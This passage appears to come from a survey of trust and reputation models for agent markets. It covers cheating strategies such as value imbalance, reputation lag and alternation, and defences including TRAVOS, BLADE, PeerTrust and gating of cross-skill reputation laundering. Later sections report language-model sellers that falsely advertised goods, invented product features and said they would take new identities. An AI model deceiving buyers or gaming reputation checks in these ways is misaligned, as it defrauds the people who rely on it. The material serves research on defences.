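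Luck could also explain much of the pattern that Xia and Wang attribute to correlation. The largest gains came from the difficulty levels, which had 9 to 12 episodes per agent and skill, and the smallest came from the harder set, which had nearly 48. Choosing the winners on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half would separate skill from luck.

Xia and Wang turn the same comparison into a screening test that a platform can run on existing logs before building a router. A pool of agents passes if choosing by skill gains at least 0.03, choosing by task gains at least 0.05, and no single agent is best at everything. The original AppWorld set passes, but the harder one does not. A platform with short logs should expect some pools to pass by chance.

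The AppWorld comparison does not test borrowing, because each skill's winner depends only on that skill's own record. With 24 episodes per agent and skill, borrowing would have reduced variance only slightly. The agents are also dated, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeekCoder and LLaMA3-70B, all released by 2024. Xia and Wang predict larger gains as markets fill with more specialised agents that have shorter records.

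*Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026) tests a router that chooses among language models. The router did better when it used the type of task to predict which model would perform well, especially when it had no earlier results to learn from. This supports separating types of task, though the models in such a pool have no incentive to manipulate their records.

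*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tests whether a language model can make these estimates itself. Each model saw a history of interactions with four peers and had to identify the one that was most reliable overall. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, most models were right more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, a much harder set, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed above 85%, while two small Qwen 3 models scored 40% to 52.5%, where guessing would score 25%. Identifying the most reliable peer overall is easier than finding the best one for a skill with only a few outcomes on record.

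### Outcomes that a program can check

Xia and Wang's estimator treats every recorded outcome as true. This is reasonable for AppWorld, where a program checks whether the agent made the payment or changed the playlist, and it doesn't matter who passes on the record. They expect this assumption to hold for code, payments and data tasks generally. Summaries, translations and other writing often have no such check, so the available evidence is customers' opinions of the result. Two customers may score the same translation differently, and a customer may lie. Borrowing evidence between skills would spread their errors too, so a truster has to judge the raters before pooling their ratings.

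## Earning trust on cheap tasks and cheating on valuable ones

An accurate record can still mislead a truster, because the peer chooses which tasks to do well. Suppose a seller makes 50 honest $1 sales, then takes $100 for goods it never sends. The beta formula counts 50 successes and one failure, so trust falls only from 0.98 to 0.96. If the seller's profit on an honest sale is a quarter of the price, it has made $12.50 from the honest sales and $100 from the fraud. Researchers call this weakness *value imbalance*.

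One remedy is to weight each outcome by its value, as Jøsang and Ismail proposed. The record then holds 50 dollars of success and 100 dollars of failure, and trust drops to 51/152, or about 0.34. The lower score helps the next buyer but not the one who lost 100 dollars, because the seller's trust was 0.98 under either rule until the fraud.

To protect the first victim, the truster must compare order sizes before it buys. With the logarithmic distance from the relief shipments and a coefficient of 1, a one-dollar sale counts as a hundredth of a success towards a hundred-dollar order. The 50 sales then add up to half a success, which gives a trust of 0.60. The seller would need 5,000 such sales to reach 0.98. But the distance is the same in both directions, so the fraud counts as only a hundredth of a failure towards the next one-dollar order, and trust for small orders stays at 0.98.

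Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) describe this incentive more generally with an economic model in *Tempting the Agent*. An agent attracts more business when its ratings are better and when more evidence supports them. An honest agent earns a fee on that business, while a dishonest one takes a much larger share once, then continues with a damaged reputation or a new identity. A better reputation therefore raises both the reward for honesty and the amount the agent can steal. If the fee is 10% and a cheat can take 80%, one theft brings in as much as eight periods of honest work, whatever the volume of business. Stealing is unprofitable for an agent that expects to trade for years but profitable for one that is about to leave.

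### Cheating before the complaints arrive

A buyer who has paid in advance finds out about a fraud only when the goods fail to arrive. Because of this *reputation lag*, a seller that makes ten sales a day and delivers in two weeks can cheat 140 buyers before the first complaint, while its trust stays at 0.98. *TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005) describes a similar gap in networks where a third party settles disputes but is not always online. A peer can start cheating when the third party goes offline and keep its good reputation until the third party returns.

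A peer can also alternate between good and bad behaviour indefinitely. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, calculated how many good dealings it needs to make up for each bad one. Suppose the beta formula gives the peer a trust of $T$ after $n$ outcomes. The peer then cheats once and behaves well $g$ times. Its trust is back at $T$ when

$$\frac{T(n+2)+g}{n+3+g}=T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{T}{1-T}$$

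To maintain a trust of 0.8, a peer needs four good dealings for each bad one. It needs nine for 0.9 and nineteen for 0.95. These ratios don't depend on $n$, so the hundredth fraud requires as many good dealings as the first.

In a sense, a trust estimate of about 0.8 is correct for a peer that keeps four promises out of five. The harm arises because the peer can choose to keep four small promises and break a large one.

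Giving recent outcomes more weight does not solve this. Salehi-Abari and White proved similar results for Regret and FIRE, which both weight outcomes this way, and for a model by Yu and Singh that raises or lowers trust by a step after each dealing. On FIRE's scale from −1 to 1, with one typical setting, six good dealings are enough to bring trust in a peer back to 0.8.

Their own defence, AER, changes the steps in Yu and Singh's model. Each failure makes all later steps up smaller and all later steps down larger. With initial step sizes of 0.1 up and 0.2 down, their formulas imply that a peer needs 4 good dealings to recover from its first failure, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 for the next four. This makes it impossible to keep cheating at regular intervals. But the steps never return to their old sizes, so honest mistakes take just as many good dealings to recover from. By the same formulas, a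 peer would need about 13,600 good dealings to recover from its tenth failure, and any honest peer that deals for long enough will have ten failures.

### Five trust models in a market with cheats

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested several of these strategies in a simulated market. They noted that designers usually test trust models against sellers that cheat at random, which shows little about sellers that cheat on purpose. Their market had 100 buyers, 1,000 products and three groups of 250 sellers. One group was honest, one cheated at random half the time, and one followed a cheating strategy. All sellers charged the same price for the same product, and buyers learned after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them.

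They attacked five models:

- Tran and Cohen's model, in which each buyer learns only from its own purchases.
- The beta model, with all buyers' reports pooled.
- TRAVOS, a variant of the beta model in which a buyer asks others only if its own experience is too thin, and discounts reports from buyers that have been inaccurate before.
- Yu and Singh's model, in a version that represents ignorance separately from distrust.
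- Basic Trunits, a model of their own. A seller must set aside a number of trust units for each sale, depending on its price. It loses them if it cheats and gains more if it is honest.

In the value-imbalance attack, the seller was honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping its ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. In the reputation-lag attack, the seller was honest for 45 days, cheated for 15, and then abandoned the account for a new one. The table shows the average cheating seller's profit over the second half of a 1,000-day run, as a percentage of the average honest seller's profit over the same period.

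| Trust model | Random cheating | Value imbalance | Reputation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 139% |
| Beta | 63% | 126% | 59% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 74% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 270% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 101% |

Cheating sellers could earn more than honest ones despite lower sales, because they had no costs when they sent nothing. A fraudulent sale earned four times the profit of an honest sale at the same price. Under the beta model, sellers using value imbalance sold a fifth less than honest sellers but made 26% more profit.

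TRAVOS did worse than the simpler beta model in both attacks. Once a TRAVOS buyer has enough experience with a seller, it stops consulting other buyers, so their warnings have no effect when the seller starts cheating. Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because the units at stake rise with the price. But a seller whose business is not growing keeps gaining units it doesn't need, and it can use them for fraud without losing any honest sales.

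The beta model's good result against reputation lag depended on favourable conditions. Every buyer reported honestly to every other buyer, so buyers soon identified reliable sellers and preferred them to new accounts. But Kerr and Cohen did not tune the attacks. They also ran three attacks at once from separate accounts (these two and one that opened a new account for each round of fraud), without using knowledge of the trust model. Cheats then earned between 2.9 and 68 times as much as honest sellers. These figures depend heavily on accounts being free. Value imbalance is more worrying for a market that checks identities, because a seller can do it under one name. The percentages come from a single run per model, in a market where two thirds of sellers were dishonest, so they are better evidence that the attacks work than of how much the attacks would earn elsewhere.

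### Remembering bad periods

TrustGuard's defence against alternation combines a peer's current behaviour with its history and reacts more strongly to a decline than to an improvement. In each period, the truster averages the latest ratings to get $R$ and computes a weighted average $H$ of earlier periods. Then

$$\text{trust}=c_1R+c_2H+c_3\,(R-H)$$

where $c_3$ is larger if the peer is getting worse. In one experiment, Srivatsa and colleagues set $c_1=0.2$, $c_2=0.8$, and $c_3=0.05$ for improvements or 0.2 for declines. Under these settings, a peer with a perfect history that cheats for a whole period falls from 1 to 0.6. A peer with a completely bad history that behaves perfectly for one period rises only from 0 to 0.25.

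The history can also give bad periods extra weight. In the pessimistic version, the weight of each past period is 1 divided by its rating, so nine periods rated 0.9 and one rated 0.1 have a weighted average of 0.50, compared with an ordinary average of 0.82.

Srivatsa and colleagues measured the burden on an attacker as the average amount by which its behaviour was better than its trust value. An attacker adds to this burden by behaving well while its trust value is low and reduces it by cheating while its trust value is high. In their simulation, peers switched between good and bad behaviour every ten periods. Without the defence, the burden was close to zero. With it, memories of 5, 10 and 15 periods produced burdens in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02, so the defence worked much better when the memory was longer than the ten periods between switches.

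Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker that knows the length of the memory does best by matching its cycle to that length. They therefore store old periods in blocks that double in length, so that eight numbers cover about 256 periods. The attacker can still wait for its past behavior to disappear from the memory, but it has to wait much longer.

TrustGuard does not protect against value imbalance unless its ratings take transaction value into account. If a seller makes 49 honest one-dollar sales and commits one large fraud in the same period, $R$ is 0.98, and the formula shows almost no decline.

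### Laundering a record between skills

All of these attacks work against a single overall score. Similarity weights make it harder to use cheap sales to win a valuable order, as the one-dollar sales showed, but any weight above zero still allows some reputation laundering. Xia and Wang tested this laundering on their own estimator, which gives outcomes from related skills a weight of $\beta$.

In a test with two AppWorld skills, an attacker built up a record on note-taking tasks, which are easy, to win phone tasks that it could not do. Honest agents' scores in the two skills had a correlation of 0.86, so using an agent's record in one to predict its success in the other looked justified. The pair also easily passed Xia and Wang's screening test, with a gain of 0.19 from choosing agents by skill. The attacker had a perfect note-taking record and no phone record. With $\beta=0.1$, a single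 note-taking episode was enough for the router to send it the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

The reason is the same cancellation that gave a carrier of durable goods full trust for medical supplies. If the attacker has $m$ outcomes in the farmed skill, with an average score of $\bar x$, and none in the target skill, its estimate for the target is

$$\text{trust}=\frac{0+\beta\,m\,\bar x}{0+\beta\,m}=\bar x$$

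Both $\beta$ and $m$ drop out of the estimate, so a perfect score on one note-taking task gives the attacker a trust of 1 for phone tasks, the same as a perfect score on a thousand. Xia and Wang list 0.05 as the lowest borrowing strength at which the attack succeeded, but their algebra gives the same estimate for any value above zero.

The attacker's note-taking outcomes are real in this scenario, so a platform cannot stop it by authenticating records. The attacker can also distort the screening test. If the platform includes the attacker when it looks for the best overall agent, the measured gain from choosing by skill drops from +0.19 to −0.06, and the platform would conclude that separate scores do harm.

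Xia and Wang calculate regret from a fixed record, so they don't show how long the attack would last. On a running platform, the attacker's first phone task would fail and enter its record as direct evidence. Its trust would then fall from 1 to 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, if it had farmed one success, and to 0.71 if it had farmed 24. An attacker that farms only one success can therefore commit one fraud, or as many as it can fit in before the first failure is recorded. One fraud is enough if the task is valuable, and the attacker may be able to repeat the attack under another name.

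### Does the amount of evidence really not matter?

The cancellation happens only because the estimator has no base rate, and Xia and Wang did not test a version with one. The third column below shows the results of adding the beta formula's two imaginary outcomes, one success and one failure, to their formula with $\beta=0.1$. The fourth column also limits the total borrowed evidence to 2.7 outcomes, the limit worked out earlier for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time at one skill and 90% at the other.

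| Farmed successes | Xia and Wang's formula | With a base rate | With a base rate and a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The number of farmed successes matters again once there is a base rate. Suppose the best honest phone agent has 22 successes in 24 attempts, which gives it a trust of 0.88 if it borrows nothing. The attacker needs 67 farmed successes to overtake it, instead of one. That is a real obstacle if each success takes money or time, but a small one if a program can earn them overnight. Adding the limit keeps the attacker's trust from exceeding 0.79, however much it farms.

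The finding that one episode is enough to earn trust applies to estimators without a base rate. With any of the estimators, though, agents can build trust on low-value tasks and use it to cheat on valuable ones, because evidence from one task counts towards similar tasks. A platform that uses a plain weighted average could remove the worst of the problem by adding two imaginary outcomes to the average.

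### Four defences

Xia and Wang compared four defences, all at $\beta=0.1$ and without a base rate. Three of them left regret at 0.94.

*Correlation-based borrowing* had protected their router from misleading evidence when skills were unrelated, but it failed here, which they attribute to the high correlation between the two skills. The algebra suggests a wider problem, because the correlation multiplies $\beta$ and cancels along with it. An attacker could therefore earn trust on the target skill by performing well on any skill whose measured correlation with it is even slightly positive. In a small pool, many unrelated skills will have a positive measured correlation by chance.

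Capping the borrowed contribution failed for the same reason, since a cap shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Capping works only with a base rate, as in the last column of the table.

*Detection* flagged every agent with a perfect record in the farmed skill and no record in the target skill. It caught all the attackers, but a flag alone does not stop the router from choosing an agent. It also raised no false alarms, because the pool had no honest specialist that had yet to try the phone app. All 14 AppWorld agents had attempted every skill. In an open market, many good agents would fit the same pattern and be flagged.

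The fourth defence, a *zero-evidence gate*, stops borrowing for any agent that has no direct outcomes in the target skill, and it reduced regret to 0. To get past it, the attacker has to attempt a phone task and fail, which gives it one direct outcome and lets borrowing resume. After one failure, it needed 64 farmed successes to win phone tasks again, at an estimate of 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. After two or more failures, it did not win them even with 64, the most that Xia and Wang tried.

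An attacker can restore trust after each failure with another 64 farmed successes. By the formula, 128 farmed successes give the same 0.86 after two failures, and 192 after three. This is the ratio of good to bad dealings that Salehi-Abari and White found for alternating behaviour, divided by the borrowing strength. A trust of 0.865 requires 6.4 good dealings for each bad one, or 64 if each good dealing counts a tenth. Whether it is worthwhile to complete 64 note-taking tasks for one fraudulent phone task depends on the value of each. Xia and Wang say that the gate limits the attack without eliminating it.

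The missing base rate causes another weakness. The planted episode fails because the attacker has no phone skill. An attacker that can manage one easy phone task has perfect direct and borrowed records, so its estimate is 1 without any further farming.

The gate also puts honest agents at a disadvantage when they are new to a skill, which the AppWorld data could not show because they included no such newcomers. With borrowing and a base rate, an agent with 24 Venmo successes that has never tried Splitwise would have a trust of 0.77 for Splitwise. With the gate, its trust is 0.5, the same as a stranger's, and it may never get the first Splitwise task it needs to pass the gate. Chishti and colleagues accept a greater disadvantage, since under their separate reputation cards an agent's debugging record never helps it win security audits, even after its first one. A platform could reduce this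 disadvantage by giving newcomers a supervised trial or a low-value first task, provided that one easy success does not unlock the whole borrowed record.

### Sellers that run on language models

Kerr and Cohen wrote their cheating strategies by hand. Two 2026 simulations test whether language-model sellers find such strategies on their own, and which penalties discourage cheating.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ten-round markets with ten sellers and ten buyers, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, playing every role. The instructions told sellers to maximise profit and did not suggest cheating. A good product cost 4 dollars to make and sold for 8, while a poor one cost 2 and sold for 3. A seller could therefore make 6 dollars by advertising a poor product as good, compared with 4 dollars by selling a good one.

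In each round, the researchers asked the sellers separate questions, each with an exploitative and an honest answer. All sellers said they would sell poor goods in a final round. When asked about a bad record, 63% said they would take a new identity, and 43% said they would exploit buyers' ignorance at the start of the market. Only 23% chose the exploitative answer for value imbalance and 16% for reputation lag.

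These figures measure stated intentions. The question on value imbalance was whether the seller would cut prices to build a reputation quickly, "potentially to leverage it later". This was a poor test because many honest businesses cut prices to build a reputation, and sellers in this market could not set prices.

Actual sales are better evidence. With ratings alone, about 46 of the 357 sales per run (13%) were poor products advertised as good. Every product on offer sold, so bad ratings cost sellers nothing, and a seller interested only in profit would have cheated every time. GPT-4o was much more honest than such a seller, but still dishonest enough to harm buyers.

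Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a deposit. A buyer could challenge a claim for 1 dollar, and a seller that had falsely advertised a product as good lost 8 dollars, which turned its profit of 6 into a loss of 2. If buyers challenge false claims with probability $p$, cheating earns $6-8p$ on average, so honesty pays better once $p$ exceeds one quarter. False sales fell to 14 out of 462, or 3%, and sellers' profits and buyers' benefits both rose.

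The deposit was optional, so a cheat could leave it out, and it works only if buyers avoid claims without one. Deposits also made little difference when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices. Sellers then made 8.0 false sales per run with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between the five runs. Under two other kinds of financial pressure, deposits reduced false sales to one or none.

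Unlike a rating, a deposit is still at risk in the last round and under any identity, but it ties up money. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, suppose the fee is 10% and the theft 80%, as before, and tying up money costs 5% of the amount. Without help from reputation, the deposit would have to be about 74% of the business the agent handles to remove the immediate gain from cheating. Holding it would use up more than a third of an honest agent's fee.

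Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied a market in which the platform cannot check claims and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Four language models wrote product listings in competition with other sellers. Even when told to be honest, they made up product features in 63% to 80% of listings. Rewording the instruction did not reliably help.

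The researchers designed a penalty with two unusual features. It ignores complaints up to a threshold slightly above the normal rate of mistaken ones, and it grows with the seller's reputation:

$$\text{penalty}=c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau)$$

$D$ is the complaint rate, $\tau$ the threshold, $r$ the reputation from 0 to 1, and $c$ the overall strength. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3.6, so a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with none. This rule is the opposite of Osman and colleagues' caution rule, which protects trusted peers from surprises, and it suits a market where sellers build up trust to abuse it. Yang and colleagues justify it by assuming that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully and so complain less often, but they did not measure that effect.

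Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 96% under the beta model. Buyers also did better than under any other rule tested, partly because dishonest sellers lost reputation and therefore customers.

But the penalty alone hardly changed what the sellers wrote. They became more honest only when a program added a short note to their instructions after each drop in reputation, telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect. If the reminder disappeared once reputation recovered, the sellers started making things up again, and their behaviour began to alternate much like a deliberate cheat's. A permanent reminder after the first drop reduced the share of invented features among their additions by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma 3 and Llama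 3.3, and by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the reminder runs on the seller's side, and an owner who profits from false listings has no reason to install it.

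## Using what other agents report

The buyers in Kerr and Cohen's simulated market always told each other the truth about sellers. A truster in an open network cannot assume that other agents are honest, but it often needs their reports because it has never dealt with most of the peers it meets. An agent that reports its experience of a peer is called a *witness*.

A witness report is usually weaker than direct evidence. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) gives three conditions under which the two are equally good: the peer behaves the same way towards everyone, the witness reports truthfully, and the witness and the truster count the same results as successes. If all three hold, the truster can add the witness's successes and failures to its own.

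A witness may overpraise a partner or unfairly criticise a competitor. Two buyers may disagree about the same parcel because one cares about speed and the other about packaging. A carrier may send its best lorries to its largest customer, whose honest praise is then a poor guide to the service a small customer will get. The witness may also have hired the peer for a different kind of job.

A report therefore needs two weights, one for the witness and one for the likeness of the situation. In the beta formula, the success count becomes

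$$r=\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_j v_j w_j x_j$$

The first sum covers the truster's own outcomes and the second covers reported ones. As before, $w$ is the similarity weight. The new factor $v_j$, also from 0 to 1, is the weight of the witness. The failure count changes in the same way. Suppose a witness with a weight of 0.5 reports ten good beer sales. The truster wants to buy fish, and beer sales have a similarity weight of 0.2 for fish. Each sale then counts 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the report adds one success and raises trust from 0.5 to 0.67. Ten good beer sales to the truster itself would have raised it to 0.75.

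Multiplying the weights assumes that a witness is equally reliable on every subject. A truster with enough data could instead keep a separate $v$ for each kind of task. Most of the models below deal mainly with $v$. TRAVOS, for example, assumes that all the interactions it compares involve similar obligations.

### Fixed weights for each source

The simplest way to combine a truster's own ratings with those of witnesses is a weighted average like the one for reference contexts, with a fixed weight for each source. If the truster's own ratings average 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, witnesses' ratings average −0.3, and the truster's own ratings have twice the weight, the result is 0.3.

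In outline, Regret's agents rate each dealing on several attributes, such as price and quality, and average the ratings for each attribute, according to Teacy, Luck and colleagues in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*. They can give direct ratings more weight than reported ones. Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, developed FIRE for networks with many owners. It combines direct experience, the relationship between the agents' roles, witness reports, and references that the peer itself supplies. The peer has an incentive to supply references, which makes them easy to obtain but also likely to come from its most satisfied customers.

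Giving witnesses a low fixed weight limits the damage from lies, but Taylor and colleagues point out that it also makes the truster neglect reliable witnesses. Huynh dealt with inaccurate reports by adding a model of each reporter's credibility to FIRE. Teacy, Luck and colleagues object that Regret's designers chose its weights by intuition, with no way to tell whether other weights would give better estimates.

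### Discounting a report by the witness's past accuracy

TRAVOS learns how much weight to give each witness. The truster checks whether it has enough experience of its own by calculating how much of its beta distribution lies within a chosen margin of the mean. It asks witnesses only if that share is too low, which is why TRAVOS buyers in Kerr and Cohen's market missed warnings about cheats.

If the truster does ask, the witness reports its numbers of successes and failures with the peer. The truster converts them to an expected success rate using the beta formula and finds which of five equal intervals, or *bins*, the rate falls into. It then looks up every earlier report from this witness in the same bin and counts what happened when it dealt with those peers itself. With $C_s$ successes and $C_f$ failures, the witness's accuracy is

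$$\rho=\frac{\int_{\text{bin}}x^{C_s}(1-x)^{C_f}\,dx}{\int_0^1x^{C_s}(1-x)^{C_f}\,dx}$$

A witness's accuracy is the probability that the true success rate after similar reports lies in the bin the witness named, given the outcomes of the truster's dealings after those reports. For an unknown witness it is 0.2, because each bin covers a fifth of the scale. If the witness reports in the top bin and the truster's next ten dealings with the peers concerned all succeed, its accuracy for such reports rises to 0.91.

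The truster uses $\rho$ to pull the mean $E$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the reported beta curve towards those of a flat line, which represents ignorance:

$$\bar E=0.5+\rho\,(E-0.5),\qquad \bar\sigma=0.289+\rho\,(\sigma-0.289)$$

Finally, it works out which counts would produce a beta curve with the new mean and standard deviation, and adds those to its own.

TRAVOS adjusts the curve instead of multiplying the counts, which protects the truster from huge claims. If a witness with an accuracy of 0.5 reports a million successes, multiplying the count by 0.5 would leave half a million. TRAVOS reduces the claim to 5 successes and 1 failure. Even at an accuracy of 0.9, it leaves only about 52 successes and 2 failures. The witness reported no failures, but they appear because the adjustment moves the mean.

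However, the method can lead the truster to rely on a witness whose reports don't help it tell good peers from bad ones. Suppose a witness reports a success rate of 0.7 for every peer, and the peers succeed 70% of the time on average. The witness's accuracy in that bin approaches 1, so the truster believes it completely.

Wang and colleagues discount reports more directly, using belief and disbelief. If the truster's belief in the witness is $b_R$, and the witness reports belief $b'$ and disbelief $d'$ in the peer, then

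$$b=b_R\,b',\qquad d=b_R\,d',\qquad u=1-b-d$$

Suppose a witness reports belief $b'=0.8$ and disbelief $d'=0$ in a peer, and the agent's belief in the witness is $b_R=0.6$. The agent then derives a belief of 0.48 in the peer, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.52. Distrust of the witness increases the agent's uncertainty about the peer but never adds disbelief.

After dealing with the peer, the truster updates its trust in the witness. If $q$ measures how close the report came to the truth, from 0 to 1, and $c'$ is the certainty of the report, the truster adds $c'q$ to the witness's successes and $c'(1-q)$ to its failures. If a witness wrongly condemns a good peer after one bad dealing, its report has a certainty of 0.25 and it loses little trust. If it claims a hundred bad dealings, the certainty is 0.99, and the same mistake adds about four times as much to its failures. A witness that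 exaggerates its evidence therefore risks losing more trust if its report is wrong.

### TRAVOS against outlier removal

In a 2006 simulation, Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a beta model that discards reports far from the average. A consumer had to estimate the reliability of 101 providers it had never dealt with, using reports from 20 witnesses. The providers' true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Accurate witnesses passed on their true counts, noisy ones added random errors, and liars reversed the success rate, so that 0.9 became 0.1. Each result is a mean over 50 runs.

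With ten liars and ten accurate witnesses, TRAVOS's error fell as the consumer gained experience with the witnesses. The other model's error was never lower than TRAVOS's, and it stayed the same because that model learns nothing about individual witnesses. With 20 liars, both models did worse than simply assuming a success rate of 0.5 for every provider, which would give an average error of about 0.25. TRAVOS's error was still the smaller of the two. When all 20 witnesses were noisy but honest, the other model's method of discarding outliers worked slightly better until the consumer had about ten past interactions with each witness. Random errors tend to cancel out, so judging the witnesses individually mattered less.

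In a second test, the consumer also dealt with the providers directly. When half the witnesses lied and the consumer had ten past interactions with each witness, listening to them temporarily made its estimates worse than using its own experience alone. This did not happen with 20 past interactions. So reports can harm the estimates of a truster that does not yet know its witnesses well, even if it discounts those reports.

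### Learning what a rating means

Discounting treats any disagreement with a witness as a sign that the witness is unreliable. If a truster consistently rates the same service one star lower than a witness does, discounting may lead it to ignore the witness, when it would do better to subtract one star from the witness's ratings.

BLADE, a model that Regan, Poupart and Cohen (2006), in *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*, introduced, does this by learning how each witness's ratings depend on what sellers actually do. For a seller that is either on time or late, Bayes' rule gives

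$$P(\text{on time}\mid\text{rating})=\frac{P(\text{rating}\mid\text{on time})\,p}{P(\text{rating}\mid\text{on time})\,p+P(\text{rating}\mid\text{late})\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the probability of punctual delivery before the report. The truster learns the two rating probabilities from sellers that it and the witness both know. The full model can handle several properties at once, such as delivery time and the condition of the goods, and any set of ratings.

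In the paper's example, a buyer knows that one seller delivered on time in nine of ten dealings. A witness rates that seller "unsatisfied" nine times and "satisfied" once. The buyer infers that this witness tends to say "unsatisfied" about punctual sellers. When the witness later reports nine "satisfied" ratings for an unknown seller, the buyer concludes that the seller is usually late. The buyer doesn't need to know why the witness rates sellers this way. The witness may be lying, or it may care only about the condition of the goods and prefer a seller that packs them slowly and well.

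### The same witness under both methods

Suppose a witness has reported on five peers, and the truster has since dealt with each of them once. A "good" report has eight successes and no failures, and a "bad" report has eight failures and no successes.

| Shared peer | Witness's report | Truster's experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Late |
| B | Good | Late |
| C | Good | On time |
| D | Bad | On time |
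| E | Bad | On time |

They agree only about C. The witness now calls a sixth peer, F, good.

The witness's three earlier "good" reports preceded one success and two failures, so TRAVOS calculates an accuracy of 0.027 for such reports. It then counts the eight reported successes as only 0.08 of a success and 0.03 of a failure. Trust in F is 0.51, so the report has almost no effect.

A simplified version of BLADE assumes that every peer is either always on time or always late, and that both are equally likely at first. If we add one imaginary report of each kind, as the beta formula does with outcomes, the witness says "good" about late peers with probability 3/4 and about punctual ones with probability 2/5. The witness's "good" report about F therefore lowers the probability that F is punctual from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.75), or about 0.35.

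| Treatment of the report | Trust in F if the report is "good" | Trust in F if the report is "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Discounted (TRAVOS) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Reinterpreted (simplified BLADE) | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Discounting a report can only move an estimate towards ignorance, whereas reinterpreting it can reverse the estimate. But five shared peers are weak evidence for reversing what a witness says. If D had been late instead of punctual, the reinterpreted trust after a "good" report would be 0.45, and the report would be almost uninformative. The truster also needs experience with both good and bad peers. If it has never met a late peer, it cannot know how the witness describes one.

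Reinterpretation also lets a known liar keep its influence. Once the truster has learned to reverse a witness's reports, that witness can harm a good peer by truthfully praising it. Under discounting, such a witness has almost no effect. Reinterpretation therefore suits lasting differences in taste or standards, while discounting is safer against witnesses that deliberately change how they report.

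### BLADE with consistent and inconsistent witnesses

Regan and colleagues compared BLADE with TRAVOS and the outlier-removing beta model in a 2006 simulation. A buyer dealt directly with 11 sellers, whose success rates ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It then had to estimate the success rates of another 11 sellers, which covered the same range, using only the reports of 20 witnesses. Each report summarised 20 dealings. Deceptive witnesses reported the opposite of every outcome they saw.

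As the share of deceptive witnesses rose from none to all, the errors of TRAVOS and the beta model increased, while BLADE's did not change. The test was ideal for BLADE because the deceptive witnesses reversed everything, and a complete reversal contains as much information as the truth. With inconsistent witnesses, whose reports contained large random errors, all three models got worse and BLADE did about as well as the others.

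Neither test included a witness that is honest about every seller except one. Regan and colleagues recognise that such a witness could collude with a seller and mislead BLADE in that seller's favour. They expect the effect to be small if the buyer consults many witnesses, which assumes that most of them are not part of the collusion.

### Weighting raters by agreement

Xiong and Liu, in *PeerTrust*, compare a witness's past ratings with the truster's own. Let $X$ be the set of peers that both the witness $v$ and the truster $w$ have rated, and let $\bar s_{vx}$ and $\bar s_{wx}$ be their average ratings of peer $x$, from 0 to 1. Their similarity is

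$$\text{Sim}(v,w)=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}(\bar s_{vx}-\bar s_{wx})^2}$$

and trust in a peer is the average of its ratings, weighted by the similarity of each rater:

$$\text{trust}=\frac{\sum_i \text{Sim}(v_i,w)\,S_i}{\sum_i \text{Sim}(v_i,w)}$$

$S_i$ is the rating that witness $v_i$ gave after dealing $i$. The witness in the example disagreed with the truster about four of five peers, so its similarity is $1-\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.11. If this witness rates F at 1 and another that always agrees with the truster rates F at 0, trust in F is 0.10.

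If it is the only witness, however, trust in F is 1, because the similarity cancels out of the fraction, as the borrowing strength did. A base rate would again solve the problem. The weights are also rather high for careless raters. A witness that rates at random would disagree about half the time, which gives it a similarity of 0.29, while one that always gives the opposite rating gets 0.

Xiong and Liu also tried weighting each report by the witness's own trust value, a simpler method that assumes peers that provide good service also give honest feedback. They note that this assumption can fail, since a peer may serve its customers well and still send malicious feedback about competitors.

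Their 2004 simulation had 128 peers, of which 25% were malicious unless the experiment varied the share. Malicious peers cheated in every dealing, praised other cheats and criticised honest peers. After an average of 100 dealings per peer, a good peer estimated the trustworthiness of all the others. The error of a plain average of ratings rose almost in proportion to the share of malicious peers. Weighting raters by their own trust values worked well until malicious peers were a majority, and then rated every good peer as bad and every bad peer as good. Weighting by similarity remained accurate even when most peers were malicious.

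In another experiment, malicious peers also invented dealings to praise each other, and good peers chose the most trusted partner available. With a plain average or with trust values as weights, none of the dealings succeeded, which is worse than choosing at random. The similarity weights still worked because the colluders' ratings of outsiders differed greatly from the truster's.

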